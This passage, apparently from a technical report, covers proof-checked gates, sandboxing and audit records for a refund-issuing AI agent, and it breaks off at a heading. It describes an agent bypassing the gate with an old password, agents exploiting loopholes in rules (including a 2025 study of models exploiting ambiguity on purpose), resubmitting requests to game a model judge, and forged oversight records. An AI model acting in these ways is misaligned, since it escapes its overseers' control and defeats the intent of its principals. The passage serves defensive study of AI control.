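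A bug that Lean (2026) fixed on 28 July was more serious because it also worked against comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account. Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The proof contained no placeholders, but it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that the kernel lacked, but the old version had an unrelated gap that the proof also exploited. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

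Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if a gate requires several checkers to accept the same statement, only one of them has to be sound. An attacker then has to find a bug in every checker and a single proof that exploits them all. The July case shows that this can happen, at least when one checker is out of date.

The checkers must also be independent of each other. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a second Lean checker, written in Lean so that its developers can prove parts of it correct. Their work exposed one soundness bug. But according to the account skybrian quotes, Lean4Lean shared the July bug because it handles the relevant definitions with a port of Lean's own code.

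A false proof can also get through without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem because of a bug in a low-level library function for cutting up text. A shop that keeps its proofs can run them again after each such bug is fixed and find any refund whose proof depended on the bug.

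### Unproved and contradictory premises

A sound checker guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and accepts the theorem with a warning. It also accepts any new axiom that is correctly typed. Koomullil therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and Lean's list of the axioms it depends on contains only three standard axioms and openly declared assumptions.

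Koomullil's library has 46 audited declarations. Seventeen use no axioms, and the other 29 use only standard or declared ones. The declared axioms are mathematical statements that still need a proof, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements by a model or a person. Koomullil expects only the judgements to remain permanently. An auditor of the shop's refunds would need the same kind of list, because "proved" means something different if one premise is a model's opinion that a complaint is reasonable.

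The audit has to cover the rules and tool models as well as the agent's proof. In a dispute with the developers of a verified cryptography library, Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the library's build settings marked one module as "admitted", meaning that the tool accepts its proofs without checking them. The module's formal specification had contained an error since August 2024 and did not match the code. Nothing checked whether the two matched, yet the project's status file listed the module as verified.

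Axioms can also contradict each other. Suppose the shop's handbook sets the daily limit at 200 euros and a later fraud notice sets it at 150, and somebody enters both as axioms:

```
axiom limit : Nat
axiom handbook : limit = 200
axiom notice   : limit = 150

theorem refund_ok : 120 + 10000 + 15 ≤ limit := by
  have h1 := handbook
  have h2 := notice
  omega
```

The first premise makes the limit 200 and the second makes it 150, so 200 = 150. `omega` uses this contradiction to prove that a refund of 10,000 euros is within the limit. Lean accepts the proof because every step is valid. The list of axioms would show `handbook` and `notice`, which both look harmless.

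The shop can avoid this by writing the limit as a definition, because Lean rejects a second definition of the same name. If the shop needs axioms, it can check that some set of values makes them all true, as a solver-based gate does with its facts. The two texts would also have been harmless if they had set upper limits on the day's total, since a total of 100 euros satisfies both and the stricter limit would apply.

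A statement can also be true because it covers no cases. PC2 already blocks calls that have no modelled outcome, but its obligation can still cover no cases once a rule has been broken. This is because it covers only states in which the rules still hold, since the gate is supposed to have kept them true. Suppose a staff member issues a refund by hand and the recorded total rises to 210 euros. The agent now has to prove its next refund safe for every total that equals 210 and is at most 200. No such total exists, so the obligation is true for a refund of any size, and the gate can let any refund through. To prevent this, the control step should close the contract as soon as it reads a total above 200.

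### Keeping every payment behind the gate

Complete mediation fails if the agent has a second way to pay. Suppose the recorded total is 120 euros, and the agent finds an old password for the payment service and sends the customer 150 euros directly. If the ledger doesn't record the payment, later proofs will start from a false total. If it does, the total rises to 270 euros without any call to the gate.

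The shop could add such payments to its models, but any refund might then coincide with a direct payment that breaks the limit, so the agent could never prove that a refund is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to restrict the agent's access than to model that access. They run the agent in a sandbox with no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs the agent's model. The agent cannot read the gate's files, memory or credentials, and it can affect a running tool only through the input it submitted at the start.

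Isolation also makes the tool models easier to justify. If nothing the agent does can interfere with a running refund, the shop can study the refund tool with the agent switched off, and the findings will apply to every agent the shop might use later. Isolation doesn't have to be complete, because an agent may keep some direct access if the models cover everything it could do with that access.

Even if the agent is isolated, the shop's staff and a marketing program that sends vouchers may have their own access to the payment service. The safest solution is for the payment service to accept refunds only from the gate. If staff must be able to pay out up to 30 euros a day per customer on their own, the gate can reserve that amount and limit the agent to 170 euros.

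Even when a call goes through the gate, the call that runs may differ from the one the gate checked. The agent might prove that a refund of 60 euros complies, and the checker might correctly accept the proof, but another program could change the amount to 600 before the payment service receives it. To prevent this, the gate should store each request where only it can write, and send the payment from that copy. A script that loads a file when it runs creates the same risk, because somebody could replace the file after the check.

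The situation can also change while the gate is between two operations. PC2's delay window covers the time an agent needs to find a proof, but a busy server may also pause just before starting the payment. Ciliberto and colleagues add the longest possible pause, and everything that might change during it, to the model of the preceding operation. If nobody can limit the pause, the permission needs a time limit. For example, the payment service could refuse any instruction more than five seconds old.

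### Three ways a proved refund can be wrong

Even if the checker, the premises and the path are all correct, three more conditions must hold for the proof to apply to the real world. Let *w* be the actual situation and *s* the recorded state. Let *ρ*(*w*, *s*) mean that *s* describes *w* correctly, and let *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the real tool, given input *i*, can change the recorded state from *s* to *s*′.

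- Coverage: if the model permits the call at all, then *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) implies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′). The model includes everything that the tool can do.
- Fidelity: if *ρ*(*w*, *s*) is true when an operation starts, it stays true throughout the operation.
- Adequacy: *ρ*(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*) together imply Safe(*w*). When the records are correct and satisfy the rules, the situation is one that the rules were meant to secure.

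Coverage makes the proof apply to real outcomes as well as modelled ones, and fidelity and adequacy then make it apply to the world as well as the records. In each of the following cases, the ledger shows that a customer has received 120 euros, and the agent proves that a refund of 60 euros, with a fee of at most 15, keeps the total at or below 195.

In the first case, the payment company now charges up to 25 euros for some cards, but nobody has updated the model. The fee is 24 euros, which brings the total to 204. The ledger records this correctly, but coverage has failed and the refund has broken R3. The total is now above 200, so unless the gate stops, the agent can prove that any further refund that day complies.

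In the second case, the model of the fee is right, but fidelity fails before the agent begins its proof because an earlier refund is missing from the ledger. The request for that refund timed out, and the shop's software recorded a failure, although the payment service had already sent the customer 80 euros. The customer has actually received 200 euros, and the new refund raises the total to at least 260.

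In the third case, every record is true. An employee of a business customer is authorized to use the company's account and passes the identity check honestly. She adds her own gift card to the account and asks for a 60-euro refund for a lamp the company paid for. R1, R2 and R3 all hold, but the money goes to the wrong person because R2 permits any gift card on file, which is a failure of adequacy. The thief's gift-card refund involved both this kind of failure and a failure of fidelity.

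Monitoring can detect the first two failures. The gate can compare each new total with the range the model predicted, and the shop can compare its ledger with the payment company's statements. Comparing records would not reveal the third failure, because the records agree. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI system could search for outcomes that satisfy a contract but that nobody wants, and show them to the parties before they sign. Their example is a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require the dates to match. They have not tested the idea.

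### Keeping false facts out of the records

The remedy for the missing refund of 80 euros is to reserve the highest possible cost in the ledger before sending the payment instruction, as the shop's gate does. Ciliberto and colleagues show why this works. For each instruction *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the amount reserved in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the most that the instruction allows, and *a*ⱼ the amount actually charged, fees included. The ledger is faithful if

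*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ for every *j*.

Adding up all the instructions for one customer and day gives

Σ*a*ⱼ ≤ Σ*r*ⱼ ≤ 200.

The agent's proofs preserve the second inequality, so the actual total also stays within the limit, even while a payment is in progress or its confirmation is missing. After a timeout, the entry stays in the ledger, and a second attempt uses the same identifier so that the payment service does not pay twice. The 80 euros would have appeared in the ledger from the start, so the agent could not have proved the next refund safe. However, a refund that actually failed keeps blocking part of the customer's allowance until somebody confirms the failure.

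The argument requires that only the shop's gate issue instructions, that it make the entry before issuing each one, and that it never lower or remove an entry. The payment company must also never charge more than an instruction allows. The gate breaks the rule against lowering entries when it replaces a reserved fee with the actual one, which is safe only if the payment company cannot raise the fee later.

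A record can also become false without changing. If a customer removes a gift card, "the gift card is on file" becomes false, though "the gift card was on file at 10:00" remains true. A proof that depends on the present fact must therefore rule out changes since the last reading or rely on a commitment with an expiry time. The shop must decide whether each field in its records describes the present or a specific time in the past.

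Text from outside should not enter the records as fact. Suppose a customer writes that the bank returned this morning's refund of 120 euros, and a language model that updates the ledger enters this as fact. The recorded refund total falls to zero, so the agent can prove that a further refund of 180 euros complies, and the customer ends up with 300 euros. Confirming who sent the message does not help, since the real customer may be lying or mistaken. The shop can record that the customer made this claim, but only a notice from the payment company should lower the total.

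The software that turns such notices into ledger entries can also introduce errors. If the payment company reports amounts in cents and the software divides by 100 twice, a refund of 120 euros appears as 1.20. Every later proof would then be valid but based on the wrong amount. The shop can check for such errors by sending test payments of known amounts through the whole system and inspecting the resulting entries. Tether was tested this way with file operations.

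### Where verified software has failed

Experience with verified software supports this emphasis on what surrounds the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, which traced failures of verified systems to their specifications and their interactions with unverified components. More recently, a tester examined a program with correctness proofs in Lean and found no errors in the proven code, but two bugs outside it. One let attackers make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the software that executes Lean programs.

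A shop that adopts proofs should therefore expect most of its remaining failures to come from the parts it has not proved. Ciliberto and colleagues propose listing every assumption and deciding how to treat it: someone can prove it, a named party can take responsibility for it, tests or monitoring can reduce the risk, or the parties can accept the risk openly. For example, the payment company might take responsibility for the maximum fee, while the shop accepts that R2 may have further gaps. Taking responsibility for an assumption settles in advance who pays if it is false, but does not make it true.

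### Guaranteed safe AI and the limits of models

The same questions arise on a larger scale in guaranteed safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's behaviour against both. A valid proof would cover every situation in the model, including untested ones. Ciliberto and colleagues present PC2 as a version of this framework for agents that act through tools.

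The main doubt is whether anyone can model the world well enough. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued on philosophical grounds that a proof can relate a system to a model but cannot relate the model to the world. For a similar reason, Koomullil's certificates establish only that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Proving that a diagnosis is correct would require a formal account of the world.

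The objection that the world has too many variables has little force against a narrow digital tool. It has more against a self-driving car, because somebody would have to identify every situation in which braking or steering could lead to a crash, including whatever other drivers might do. A refund depends on a few quantities, most of which the shop created itself. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Lee's 2016 distinction between building a system to fit a model and fitting a model to an existing system. The shop can build its ledger to fit the model, and any mismatch is a bug it can fix.

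The objection that the world changes is stronger, because the shop does not control the payment company's fees or know who is typing in the chat. The shop can reduce its dependence on such facts with agreed limits and safety margins, but it cannot prove that the payment company will honour an agreement.

Narrow tools protect least against an incomplete specification. R2 is one line about two kinds of destination, yet it failed to express what the shop wanted. The agent may also make such gaps more harmful. If it searches hard for refunds it can prove compliant, it is more likely to find ones that satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose.

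Some tools are digital but not narrow in this sense. A model of an email tool can represent exactly which document goes to which address, and a proof can show that no customer's data leaves the shop. But no model the shop could write would cover what the recipient will believe or do after reading the message.

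## Recording the evidence so that others can check it

Suppose an auditor asks in March why the agent issued a 60-euro refund the previous October. By then the shop has changed its rules twice, installed a newer proof checker and added thousands of entries to its ledger. The gate may have decided correctly, but nobody can verify this unless the shop kept everything the decision depended on. Regulators have begun to take an interest in such records. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) cites the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. The report covers, for the first time, supervision and record-keeping for agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

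### What a record must bind together

For the refund of 60 euros to a customer who had already received 120 that day, the record could consist of two entries:

```
Entry 1, written before the payment
{
  "action":  {"id": "r-7731", "tool": "refund", "customer": "k-92f4",
              "order": "481207", "amount": "60.00", "to": "card"},
  "rule":    {"name": "R3", "version": "4"},
  "facts":   {"total_today": "120.00", "max_fee": "15.00",
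              "ledger_entry": "90412"},
  "proof":   "steps showing that 120 + 60 + 15 <= 200",
  "checker": {"program": "refund-gate", "version": "2.3"},
  "time":    "2026-10-05T10:04:12Z"
}

Entry 2, written after the payment
{
  "follows": "hash of entry 1",
  "outcome": {"paid": "60.00", "fee": "2.00",
              "reply": "hash of the payment company's reply"},
  "time":    "2026-10-05T10:04:15Z"
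}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data. Finding two different pieces of data with the same hash is practically impossible, so if somebody changes entry 1, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in entry 2. The example covers only R3. A complete record would also contain the evidence for R1 and R2, such as the identity service's entry.

Each field rules out a particular false claim:

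| Missing field | False claim the shop could make |
|---|---|
| Action | This proof covers a refund to another customer, who had in fact already received 190 euros |
| Rule version | The refund complied with the limit in force, which was in fact 150 euros that day |
| Facts | The customer had received 120 euros, when the ledger in fact showed 140 |
| Proof | The gate established that the refund would comply, when it had only found that it might |
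| Checker | The current checker accepted the proof, when in fact an old version with a known bug did |
| Time | The gate checked the refund before paying, when staff in fact wrote the proof after a complaint |
| Outcome | The fee was 2 euros, when it was in fact 24 |

The shop must also bind the fields to each other by hashing and signing the entry as a whole. If it signed each field separately, it could combine Monday's proof with Tuesday's payment, and every signature would still be valid. The identifier `r-7731` limits the record to one payment. Without it, the same record could justify two identical refunds to the same customer.

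Two programs can compute different hashes for the same data if one writes an amount as 60.0 and the other as 60.00, or if they put the fields in a different order. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) therefore prescribes a single order for the fields and forbids floating-point numbers in any data that goes into a hash.

A person's approval needs the same treatment as a proof, because an agent may change the amount or recipient of a refund after someone approves it. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose tying each approval to a hash of exactly what the person saw, a time limit, and the conditions where the approval applies. They also warn of "certificate laundering", in which a weak certifier approves a high-risk action outside its authority. An auditor therefore needs to know which checker accepted the refund and whether the shop had authorized that checker to decide such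 cases.

### Evidence before the payment and records after it

Entry 1 records why the gate permitted the refund, and entry 2 records what happened. Only entry 1 can prevent a violation, because the gate can withhold the money until that entry is complete. Entry 2 is written after the payment, so evidence missing from it can't stop the payment and may go unnoticed.

A proof doesn't show when it was written. The inequality 120 + 60 + 15 ≤ 200 is always true, so the shop could write a valid proof after the auditor's letter arrives. To show that the proof existed earlier, the shop can send the hash of entry 1 to a transparency log before paying the refund. A transparency log is a list run by another organization, which only adds entries and returns a signed receipt for each one. If the shop controls neither the log's clock nor the payment company's, a receipt with an earlier time than the payment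 company's record of the refund shows that the evidence existed before the money moved.

When a company imports older records, for example because it is changing systems, Mih requires it to mark them as "backfilled" and to state both when the action supposedly took place and when the record was imported. The verifier must reject the record if the two times are identical, because a forger would use identical times to make an import look like an original. Registering an imported record in a log shows that the record existed when it was registered, but not that the action happened at the stated time.

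Records should also describe an action's outcome carefully. Mih distinguishes five states: planned, dispatched, confirmed, failed and reverted. "Dispatched" means the request has gone out but nobody has observed the result. A record may use "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the reply. The 80-euro refund that timed out and went missing from the shop's ledger should have been recorded as "dispatched", not "failed".

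The record should include refusals as well. If the shop records only completed refunds, an auditor cannot tell whether the gate has ever blocked a refund. Mih therefore requires a record of every decision.

### What signatures, attestation and proofs establish

Four kinds of evidence can support the refund record:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this record | The contents, or the holder's authority |
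| Hardware attestation | A particular program was running in a protected part of a processor | The program's rules, or the facts it received |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation on hidden inputs gives this result | The hidden inputs, or the choice of computation |
| Logical proof | The rule follows from the stated facts | The facts, or when somebody wrote the proof |

The shop signs a record with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Mih points out that a valid signature does not show that the signer was entitled to act for the company. The verifier needs a separate list of authorized keys. A signature also does not make the contents true, since the shop can sign a record that falsely states that 140 + 60 + 15 is at most 200.

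Hardware attestation uses processors that can run a program in an isolated area and sign a hash of it. An auditor could use this to confirm that version 2.3 of the gate was running, rather than a modified copy that approves everything. But Rhodes and Kang note that an attested program can still carry out an unauthorized sequence of actions. The attestation would still be valid even if version 2.3 contained a mistranslated R3.

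A zero-knowledge proof lets the shop convince an auditor that the refund satisfies R3 without revealing how much the customer had received:

1. When the shop makes the ledger entry, it combines the total of 120 euros with a long random number and publishes the hash.
2. Later it proves that it knows a total and a random number that produce this hash, and that the total plus 75 euros (the refund and the maximum fee) is at most 200.
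3. The auditor checks the proof using only the published hash, the amount, the maximum fee and the limit.

Without the link to the published hash, the shop would prove only that some total of at most 125 euros exists, which is true no matter what the customer received.

None of these can replace the others. Anyone can write a logical proof, so it does not show who is responsible for the refund, and a signature does not show that the arithmetic is right. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a proof checker accepts some proof of R3 while hiding both the proof and the facts. However, the shop could produce it a year later, so it does not show that the gate ran the check before paying. Attestation can help show that, but only for whatever rules the program contains. If the ledger is missing an earlier payment, all four can be valid even though the refund breaks R3.

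The larger a computation is, the more work it takes to produce a zero-knowledge proof of it. Checking R3 takes two additions and a comparison. Checking a long Lean proof takes far more steps, and running a language model takes more still, since a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token. For R3 the shop needs a proof of only the policy check, because the limit is the same whichever model wrote the call. It would need a proof of the model's output only if a rule required a particular model or relied on a model's answer as a fact.

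In their research agenda, Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge certificates for properties of a whole trace. Such a certificate could show that an agent used only authorized sources, stayed within its query budget or sent no personal data to an unauthorized component, without revealing the agent's prompts or the documents it read.

### Records of a whole run in Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang want an auditor to be able to check an agent's entire run. Their record has three parts. A contract defines what the agent may do and for how long. A trace contains the signed events, each including the hash of the previous one. A replay context stores what an auditor needs to repeat the run, such as the model version, the policy, the random seeds and the replies from tools.

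A program accepts the record if it is well formed and passes five checks:

1. The run starts with a valid authorization under a contract that nobody has revoked.
2. Every action with an effect refers to a decision in which the gate allowed it.
3. Nothing that follows from a refused action has an effect.
4. The events form an unbroken chain of hashes with valid signatures.
5. The hashes in the events match the replay context.

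The second check confirms that the gate allowed the refund, but not that the decision was correct. If the gate miscalculates the day's total and signs its approval, the record still passes. So the "proof" in the title is mainly evidence that the system followed its procedure. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge a related limit, which is that records of harmful actions are valid if the contract authorizes those actions.

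Only one component has the credentials to pay, and it must receive a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each payment, which ensures that no payment is missing from the trace. However, if the server crashes just after the acknowledgement, the trace contains a refund that never happened, so the shop would still need an entry for the outcome.

The main theorem limits the probability that an attacker can get a false record accepted. If the signatures and hashes are secure, this probability is at most

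*ε*(missing) + *ε*(undeclared) + *ε*(clock),

plus a negligible amount. The three terms are the probabilities that an effect escapes the trace, that an action depends on an input nobody declared, and that the recorder's clock fails. Cryptography cannot reduce any of them. They depend on how well the shop manages its passwords, software and servers, and Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gate's or the recorder's keys.

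The prototype runs on a single computer. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which raised the time for one simple call from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. A typical trace of eight events is about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, excluding the stored tool replies and documents, which can make the record 10 to 100 times larger. The checker rejected every trace in which the researchers had altered events or bypassed the gate, in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. The hash chain and the required gate decision make this result inevitable, so Rhodes and Kang treat it as confirmation that the mechanism works, not as a measure of security.

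### Structured evidence in Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) borrows its name from proof-carrying code but uses "proof" to mean a bundle of structured evidence, which contains a summary, the evidence behind the decision, the results of several checks and a hash. No proof checker verifies that a rule follows from the facts.

Wang's system is meant to produce one kind of record for many agent platforms. Publishing the same company data might be a shell command on one platform and a tool call on another. The system creates the record in five steps: it evaluates the proposed action, opens a record, notes what the agent assumed, waits for approval if necessary and enters the outcome. For the refund, one assumption might be that the card on the order is still valid. The system can later recompute the decision from the stored data and report whether the policy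 or the assessed risk has changed since.

The record also shows whether a person could have stopped the action by withholding approval. Some platforms can pause an action until a person approves it, while others only report it afterwards. An entry that reads only "approved" would hide this difference.

Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four types of platform, which gave 96 traces. The system had to decide whether to allow an action, simulate it first, request approval or block it. It chose correctly every time, while a set of fixed rules did so 58.3 percent of the time. This is weak evidence because the benchmark is Wang's own and the traces contain only 24 distinct scenarios. Wang also withholds the scenarios and the decision thresholds, so nobody else can repeat the test.

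Two other results are more informative. On average, the platforms supplied only 51.6 percent of the expected reports, mainly because some expose little of their internal activity. When Wang removed the component that protects the records' integrity, the system's decisions remained perfect, but the bundles no longer had stable hashes, so nobody could verify the records.

### The agent action capsule draft

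Mih proposes the Agent Action Capsule, a common format for such records, for use with SCITT, an architecture for signed statements and transparency logs. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. The latest version, 06, is dated 24 November 2026 and expires on 28 May 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

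The format is still changing. The July version used format 2, but the current draft accepts only records in format 4, so a program that follows the current draft must reject a capsule from July. A shop that has to keep its records for years would also have to keep the old verification software.

A capsule lists each rule the gate checked with the result "pass" or "fail", and it can include a hash of the evidence. The rule itself and its thresholds stay in a private document. Mih therefore defines two classes of verifier. A Class 1 verifier recomputes the hashes and looks for missing fields and contradictions, such as a refused action that is recorded as having had an effect. A Class 2 verifier also has the private document and the evidence, so it can check whether the gate applied the right thresholds.

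Mih's company, Action State Group, has published implementations in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. All four offer only Class 1 verification, not Class 2, so they can confirm structural validity (that the refund record is well formed and unaltered) but not formal compliance (that the refund satisfies R3). Action State Group also runs the public log that the draft lists among its implementations, so a company that wants an independent witness might prefer a log run by somebody else.

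A capsule states who vouches for the outcome. The strongest grade means the gate itself observed the action's effect, and a weaker one means the software running the action reported success. Even the strongest grade relies on an honest recorder. In the July version, Mih concedes that a dishonest system without an outside witness can produce a valid record of something that never happened. A forged reply from the payment service can also deceive an honest recorder. The payment company could reduce both risks by signing its own account of the refund, and the capsule has a field for linking to that account.

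A capsule has one field for who approved the action, a person or a policy, and another for whether a person really made the decision. The format does not allow "policy" in the first and "yes" in the second, so it prevents only records that contradict themselves. A dishonest company can still present an automatic approval as human oversight by entering "human" in the first field and "yes" in the second. Mih's claim that the format prevents this is too strong.

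An auditor can use a log to detect that somebody has replaced or removed a registered capsule, but not that the shop never made one. To find missing capsules, the auditor would have to compare the shop's records with the payment company's list of refunds.

### What an auditor may see

The evidence an auditor needs contains the customer's personal data. Mih warns that nobody can retract a capsule after registration, so a company that puts private data in one can never undo the mistake. The draft therefore bans user identifiers and passwords from capsules, even as hashes.

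Hashing a value often does little to hide it. Suppose the shop replaces the day's total with its hash. If the total lies between 0.00 and 200.00 euros, there are only 20,001 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all and find the match in a fraction of a second. Adding a long random number, known as a salt, before hashing prevents this. The shop keeps the salt and gives it to an auditor who needs to check the value. If the shop later destroys the salt and the original data, nobody can use the hash left in the log to guess the total.

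The ban on identifiers conflicts with the need to tie each proof to one customer. Mih's solution is a code that only authorized parties can link to a person, such as `k-92f4` in the example. A companion draft, *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), applies salted hashes to individual fields. The shop could then show the payment company the amount and the auditor the total, and each could check its part against the same record.

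Zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less, but they make errors in the ledger harder to find. In the case of the missing refund, the ledger showed 120 euros, but the payment company had sent the customer 200. An auditor who sees the ledger total can find the error by comparing it with the payment company's statement. An auditor can't do this with only a zero-knowledge proof, because it shows that the recorded total satisfies R3 without revealing the total. The shop could let one trusted auditor inspect a random sample of complete records and give everyone else the proofs.

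## Handling rules that call for judgement

R4 allows goodwill refunds only for reasonable complaints. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived two days late, after the birthday she bought it for. She wants to keep it and get 30 euros back. The carrier's record can confirm the delay, but no record shows whether the complaint is reasonable. A person or a system has to judge that, and a proof can only take the verdict as an input.

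### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what drivers must do and a camera can check it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver complied and can consider fog or a medical emergency. Rules such as R3 take more work to write but are easy to apply. Standards such as R4 are quick to write and can adapt to unforeseen cases, but applying them requires judgement, and two people may judge the same case differently.

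Rules also contain words with unclear limits, a property the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that the word alone cannot settle such cases, so somebody has to choose. R2 has the same problem when a customer pays for one order with two cards. For "reasonable", the unclear cases probably outnumber the clear ones.

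In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared AI alignment to incomplete contracting, the economic theory of agreements that leave some situations unaddressed. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, and writing down everything they do foresee would cost too much. Contracts between people still work because courts and customs supply unwritten terms. A worker who has to carry boxes across a room knows not to knock over a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. A machine that follows only the written objective lacks these unwritten terms, so it can do everything the objective specifies and still defeat its purpose. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent that optimizes within the clauses of a contract will exploit exactly those places where the clauses and the purpose diverge.

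### A refund sequence that defeats the rules

The following sequence satisfies R1, R2 and R3:

1. On Monday at 23:40, a customer passes the identity check in a chat on a shared computer. She asks a question and leaves the chat open.
2. Her flatmate takes over the chat and complains about the colour of a 540-euro sofa. The agent reads the order. The customer had paid with a prepaid card, which she has since given to the flatmate.
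3. At 23:50 the agent refunds 180 euros to that card as a goodwill payment.
4. It refunds another 180 euros at 00:10 on Tuesday and the last 180 euros at 00:10 on Wednesday.

The identity check came before the agent read the order, the money went to the original payment method, and even with a fee of up to 15 euros, no day's total exceeds 195 euros. Yet someone other than the customer has seen her order and received money she paid. The sofa is still in the flat, and the shop has lost its full price, two thirds of it within 20 minutes.

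The shop could add an expiry time to the identity check and a weekly limit to R3, but another sequence would probably get around the new rules. R4 would have prevented the loss, because hardly anyone would think it reasonable to refund the full price of a sofa the customer keeps. But whoever applies R4 has to see the whole sequence, because a single refund of 180 euros, a third of the price, might look like fair compensation for the wrong colour.

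### Models that exploit ambiguous instructions

In the sofa example, the agent may have failed to notice the gaps. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tests whether models use an ambiguity on purpose. Each model had instructions to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving away exactly one counted as exploiting the loophole. In a separate multiple-choice question, the model had to say whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

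Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials (66 percent), although it always answered the separate question correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one object.

Another experiment used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. The researchers swapped the payouts between trials, so a model could score above average only by switching to whichever reading favoured it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this the most of the commercial models, but no model did it consistently.

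These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's. A company can create the same conflict by accident. If the shop rewards its agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent has a reason to interpret "reasonable" broadly. The agent should therefore not decide whether a complaint satisfies R4.

### Replacing the standard with a measurable proxy

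The shop could replace R4 with a rule that pays 5 euros for each day of delay, up to 30 euros. The customer with the late lamp would get 10 euros. The gate could prove from the carrier's record that this amount matches the days of delay, but not that her complaint is reasonable. She would get nothing if the lamp had arrived on the promised day, an hour after the party, and a customer who knew the rule could miss the first delivery on purpose.

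Proxies are more useful as limits around a judgement. The shop could allow at most 30 euros of goodwill per order and one goodwill refund per customer every three months. These limits cap the cost of a wrong judgement, though they do not define "reasonable". They would have stopped the sofa refunds at the first payment.

### Appointing a judge

In PC2, parties who cannot express a requirement as a formula can appoint an expert. The expert is a procedure they fix when they sign the contract, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, or a human reviewer. The agent consults the expert through a tool, the gate records the answer, and later proofs can use the record like any other fact. A pending assessment cannot support a proof. In the travel contract, the expert gives the agency's preferred hotel a 5, which is too low for a booking. When the agent asks again, the tool returns the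 recorded 5.

Recording the verdict matters because a model may give different verdicts on the same question. If the model wrongly approves a particular complaint one time in ten, an agent that can submit it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

The recorded verdict applies only to the same object and the same evidence, so an agent that writes the summary the judge reads can change a sentence and ask again. The shop should send the judge the customer's original message and the order records, limit the number of requests, and define what counts as new evidence, such as a photograph. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend similar precautions, along with testing the expert on borderline and adversarial cases. They warn that a hotel's description could be written to win a good rating. The shop has the same problem because the customer who wants the money also writes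 the complaint.

For a complaint *x*, let *J*(*x*) be the recorded verdict. The gate then enforces

goodwill(*x*) → *J*(*x*) = yes.

A valid proof establishes that the judge said yes. To conclude that the complaint is reasonable, one needs a further premise:

*J*(*x*) = yes → reasonable(*x*).

No proof checker can verify this premise, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints are unreasonable, and the judge approves 5 of those and 76 of the 80 reasonable ones. The shop then pays 81 refunds, each with a valid proof, but 5 of them break R4 as the shop meant it.

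Sapien, the policy engine of Tiffany and colleagues, uses model judges in a more limited way. A policy can have a model answer a yes-or-no question about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a certain document. The judge receives only the text it needs for the question, not the agent's whole history, so an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions. The answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits. If an attacker fools the judge, the agent can send a false summary, but only in one email to the permitted recipient.

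The shop can apply this to R4 by releasing money only if the judge approves and the action also complies with R1 to R3 and the goodwill limits. Even a judge that approves everything could then release no more than 30 euros per order. If the judge's approval could override the limits, deceiving the judge once might release any amount.

A judge can still answer a narrow question wrongly. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, a judge rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank's data listed it as a one-time payment. A narrow question may also leave out part of the standard. A judge can easily decide whether a message describes a specific problem with an order, but a customer who sends the same birthday story every month would pass that test each time. To catch this, the shop must show the judge the customer's earlier complaints or rely on the three-month limit.

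### How accurate model judges are

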